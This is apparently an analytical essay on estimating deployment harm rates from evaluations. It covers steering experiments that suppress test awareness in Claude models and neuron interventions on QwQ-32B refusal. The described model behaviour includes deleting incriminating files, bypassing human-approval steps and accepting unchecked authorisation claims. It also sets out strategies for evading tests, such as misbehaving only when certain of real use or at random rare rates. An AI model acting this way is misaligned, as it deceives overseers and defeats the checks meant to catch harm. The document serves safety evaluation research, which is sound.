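For refusal, a developer can measure Pr[H | off] by sampling the model's answers to the off-events that a scan finds. About 100 independent off-events, with several answers each, would give an estimate accurate to within roughly 10 percentage points. Reviewers should grade how harmful each answer is, not just whether the model refused, because some answers that aren't refusals are useless to an attacker, as in Ivanova's Belarusian tests.

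Evaluation awareness, by contrast, is off in nearly all real use, so the rate of harm in deployment almost equals Pr[H | off]. Tests that the model recognises as tests mostly measure Pr[H | on], so researchers have tried suppressing awareness during tests to estimate Pr[H | off].

### Suppressing awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, an outside group that tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, couldn't rule out that evaluation awareness explained some of the model's low deception rates. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes an attempt to find out, which included a test with 100 invented situations that tempt the model to misbehave, for instance by deleting evidence against itself. The model misbehaved in none of them, but it mentioned being tested in over 80%. That leaves fewer than 20 answers in which it didn't mention being tested, and no failures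 in 20 would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 14%.

The researchers picked 14 directions that might represent evaluation awareness. Ten came from a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into features people can try to interpret. These ten had labels such as "Fake or suspicious content". The other four were differences between paired prompts, such as one describing a simulated test and one describing a conversation with a user. The researchers steered the model away from one direction at a time, at every token.

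| Test | Mentions a test, unsteered | Misbehaves, unsteered | Misbehaves, awareness suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tempting situations (100 prompts) | over 80% | 0% | 0% to 8–9%, depending on direction |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | up to a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

Steering against ten random features never caused misbehaviour in the tempting situations, so arbitrary disturbance of the model doesn't explain the increase. The size of the increase is much less certain. The highest figure comes from the best of 14 directions, at strengths the researchers had tuned for a large effect, and with 100 prompts its 95% interval runs from about 4% to 16%. Steering may also have impaired the model's reasoning. In one case, the steered model deleted incriminating files without the usual deliberation. Its unsteered answer to the same prompt hadn't mentioned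 a test, which suggests that unspoken awareness of being tested can also affect behaviour.

Even with awareness suppressed, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved less often than the older Claude Sonnet 4, which did so in about 11% of the tempting situations and over 40% of the sabotage tests. An earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 was more sensitive to the steering and sometimes did worse than Sonnet 4. Anthropic concludes that awareness explains some, but not all, of the improvement during training. That seems right, though the financial-crimes result shows that the effect depends heavily on the test.

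### A model whose deployed behaviour is known

Nobody knows what Sonnet 4.5 would do if those situations were real, so there is nothing to check the steered results against. In a 2025 paper, Tim Hua and colleagues avoided this problem by training models to behave differently in tests and in deployment. The models learned a harmless difference, adding type hints (labels for the kind of data Python code handles) mainly when they were being evaluated.

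Hua and colleagues built a steering direction from 16 pairs of prompts, each contrasting evaluation with deployment. Steering made a model behave more as it did in deployment, even when the prompt still contained a sign of a test, according to the summary in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal Through Neuron-Level Intervention* (Feng, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026). Steering can therefore reveal deployed behaviour in at least one case where researchers already knew what that behaviour was, because they had implanted a coding habit on purpose. A harmful tendency that arose by accident may be harder to reveal.

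A researcher at the UK AI Security Institute used the simplest of these models to study what the model does not mention. Its training documents stated that evaluators like type hints and users prefer plain code. The model used type hints about 70% of the time when told it was being evaluated and 12% when told it was deployed, and it mentioned the evaluation in essentially all of the cases that made up the difference. When told to answer without reasoning, it still used type hints more often in evaluations (about 25% against 11%), but it almost never mentioned being tested.

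The researcher also resampled answers that mentioned the evaluation until the mention disappeared. About half of the new answers still had type hints, far above the rate in deployment. Estimating Pr[H | off] from only the evaluation answers that don't mention the evaluation would therefore be a mistake. These results came from one model and changed considerably with prompt wording.

### Later Claude models

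Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model, describes a similar experiment with better controls. It covered 200 simulated scenarios, weighted towards those in which the model often mentions being tested. The researchers suppressed three directions related to evaluation awareness. As controls, they used five directions from pairs of sentences on unrelated subjects, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it.

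Only one of the three directions clearly lowered spoken awareness and raised misbehaviour. It came from descriptions of an agent that acts differently when observed, so it may represent misbehaviour as well as being watched. Another direction raised misbehaviour without significantly lowering spoken awareness, and the third had no clear effect. Some controls also changed misbehaviour by a comparable amount, so this is weaker evidence than the Sonnet 4.5 result.

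The largest increases were in accepting claims of authorisation that the model couldn't check and in bypassing steps that required human approval. The model often identified the problem in its reasoning but went ahead anyway. Anthropic suggests that awareness of being tested may affect whether the model acts on a concern more than whether it notices one. Anthropic also reports that the internal representations of Claude Sonnet 5, another 2026 model, largely distinguish tests from real use, but that this awareness has had only modest effects on behaviour so far.

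Harm can also occur while awareness is on. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 includes a measure of seriously harmful actions taken after the model concludes that its situation isn't real. Mythos 5.1 scored better on this than Mythos 5. Using natural language autoencoders on an early snapshot, the researchers also found cases in which the model appeared to treat a request as a fake safety test and complied anyway. If a model mistakes a real system for a test in this way, it does real damage. Pr[H | on] therefore isn't zero, though it gets a small weight because awareness is on in so little real traffic.

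### Does changing awareness change refusal?

When steering lowers both awareness and refusal, the model may refuse less because it no longer represents the request as a test, or the steering may weaken refusal directly. Feng and colleagues applied Hua and colleagues' type of steering to QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, using harmful tasks for AI agents. Refusals fell from 31.0% to 23.1%, while spoken awareness fell only from 14.0% to 11.0%. That looks more like a direct effect on refusal.

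Feng and colleagues studied individual neurons to separate the two explanations. A neuron here is a single number inside a layer. The model multiplies it by a fixed vector and adds the result to the activation. They ranked about 1.8 million neurons by how much their values differed between sentences that mention a test and the rest of the same reasoning. They then held each top-ranked neuron at its average value over the other sentences. Holding 5,000 neurons this way cut the rate of spoken awareness to at most 1.4%, from a range of 12.6% to 51.8% across models and benchmarks.

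In QwQ-32B, holding 1,000 neurons sharply reduced how often the model mentioned being tested but barely changed how often it refused. Holding more neurons reduced refusal too. The missing mentions of testing can't be the main reason, because refusal also fell on questions where the model hadn't mentioned a test before the intervention. On those questions, holding 30,000 neurons lowered the refusal rate from 56.5% to 46.4%, while holding random neurons lowered it to 54.5%.

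The researchers then held the same neurons but left each layer's output along the refusal direction unchanged. This brought back about half of the lost refusals, while spoken awareness stayed low. They split the total drop in refusals into three parts:

- 4% to 10% came from removing the words about testing.
- 39% to 47% came from weaker unspoken awareness or other internal changes.
- 48% to 57% came from the neurons' direct effect on the refusal direction.

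These ranges cover the estimates for three sizes of intervention, and the uncertainty in each estimate is larger than the ranges suggest. With 10,000 neurons, for example, the 95% interval for the direct effect was 35% to 83%.

Suppressing awareness can lower refusal, but a small intervention can change awareness and almost nothing else, and restoring refusal doesn't restore spoken awareness. In QwQ-32B, lower awareness explains at most about half of the drop in refusals. If Anthropic's steering has a similar side effect, its results overstate how much Claude would misbehave in real use. Whether it does is uncertain, because the decomposition covers only one model's refusals of harmful requests, whereas many of Anthropic's tests concern harmful actions the model takes on its own.

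### Recognising deployment

A low score for "this is a test" could mean either that the model doesn't represent whether it is being tested, or that it strongly represents its situation as real. These experiments treat both cases as the same state of low awareness. Some researchers argue that the difference between them matters more than evaluation awareness does.

A misaligned model that misbehaves unless it recognises a test has to recognise every test to avoid being caught. If it recognises each one independently with 99% probability, its chance of getting through 1,000 tests is about 1 in 23,000. A model that behaves well by default and misbehaves only when it is sure that it is in real use would pass every test that doesn't convince it the use is real, even if it never recognised one as a test. To do harm, it would need only a few real situations that are too detailed to fake. It would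 pass up many opportunities, but the ones it took could be the most damaging.

An average rate of low test awareness can't distinguish a harmless model from a misaligned one that misbehaves only when it is certain it is in real use. For example, awareness might be off in 99.5% of real contexts for both. If the misaligned model is certain in 1 real context in 100,000 and misbehaves in half of those, it does harm 5 times per million contexts. Suppressing awareness in tests might not expose it either, because removing signs of a test doesn't make a model certain that its situation is real. It would be better to apply the estimators to a score for that certainty, measured in contexts where misbehaviour would be serious.

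One objection to the concept of deployment awareness is that real use also has consequences for the model. Developers monitor and retrain deployed models, and they can build tests from real conversations. A strategic model's behaviour would therefore depend less on whether it is being tested than on whether an action could backfire and how much the model would gain from it. This is a good objection, but it makes measurement harder. A model might misbehave only where it expects nobody to keep logs, and a probe for "this is real use" would miss that. Measuring a long list of such beliefs could create false confidence, because the list may omit the one that matters.

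Another reply is that such a strategy requires planning, which monitors might find in the model's reasoning or activations. This is a real defence for now, but it would weaken if training against visible scheming favoured models that behave cautiously without reasoning about doing so.

More realistic tests could also make a model certain when it shouldn't be. For Mythos 5, Anthropic compared real internal coding sessions with test scenarios built from such sessions. Probes gave similar scores for test awareness in both, but natural language autoencoders and direct questions to the model still showed markedly more awareness in the tests. Some dangerous situations are so strange that a model might suspect a test even when they are real. Its behaviour in tests it recognises would then be informative about how it acts in those situations. Anthropic doesn't have enough real high-stakes transcripts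 to tell whether this happens.

There is also little sign that current models follow this strategy. Anthropic finds that its deployed models have behaved broadly as its tests predicted. That is good evidence against frequent misbehaviour, but weak evidence against misbehaviour that happens a few times in a million contexts.

A model could exploit the difference in scale between testing and deployment without telling them apart, by misbehaving at random in 1 of 10,000 contexts. It would have a 90% chance of passing 1,000 tests, and would then misbehave about 100 times in a million uses. To test whether models can do this, Anthropic told them to take a harmless action 1% of the time. Without a supplied source of randomness or a procedure for making one, Mythos 5.1 never took the action in 4,000 attempts per setting, when a 1% rate would give about 40. With such help, it took the action, but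 less than 1% of the time. Current models therefore seem unable to carry out this strategy unaided.

### From one use to many

If each use has the same probability h of harm, and uses are independent, the chance of at least one harmful event in n uses is

1 − (1 − h)ⁿ ≈ 1 − e^(−nh).

If events occur independently at a rate of one in a million uses, the chance of at least one is 63% after a million uses and 99.3% after 5 million. The expected number of events in n uses at rate h is nh, whether or not the events are independent.

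Suppose harmful events always fill whole conversations of 20 turns. A million turns then contain 50,000 separate chances for harm, and the chance of at least one harmful event falls from 63% to about 5%. The expected number of events is still one, because each affected conversation contains 20. Developers therefore need different calculations to estimate whether any harm will occur and how much.

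The formula is also wrong when the rate is uncertain, because every use shares the same model and so the same unknown rate. Suppose h is equally likely to be 1 in a million or 1 in 100 million. Putting the average rate into the formula gives a 99% chance of harm in 10 million uses. The correct figure is the average of the two separate chances, about 55%. In both of these examples, assuming independence makes at least one event seem more likely than it is. The same assumption makes it seem less likely than it is when one event causes others, as when a user finds a prompt that works and posts it online. The expected number of events then rises too.

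Rates also change when traffic does. In the earlier example, 0.5% of the requests that a model should refuse were in languages where the refusal signal was usually off, and the overall off-rate was 1 in 154. If the product becomes popular with speakers of those languages and the share rises to 2%, the off-rate becomes 1 in 50, although the model hasn't changed. If h varies from day to day, nh becomes the sum of each day's uses times that day's rate, and a scan of one month's traffic can't measure the rates for later days.

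Attackers can change the total even more. If a share η of uses come from attackers who succeed at rate a, the overall rate is

(1 − η) × h + η × a.

If h is 1 in a million, attackers make up 1 in 10,000 uses and their success rate is 10%, attackers cause about 10 of every 11 harmful events. Halving the rate for ordinary users would lower the total by less than 5%. The value of a can also change, because attackers reword failed requests and repeat the ones that work. A developer can estimate h by sampling ordinary use, but adversarial search is the more relevant test for attackers, and even a low success rate in that test may not last once people share what works.
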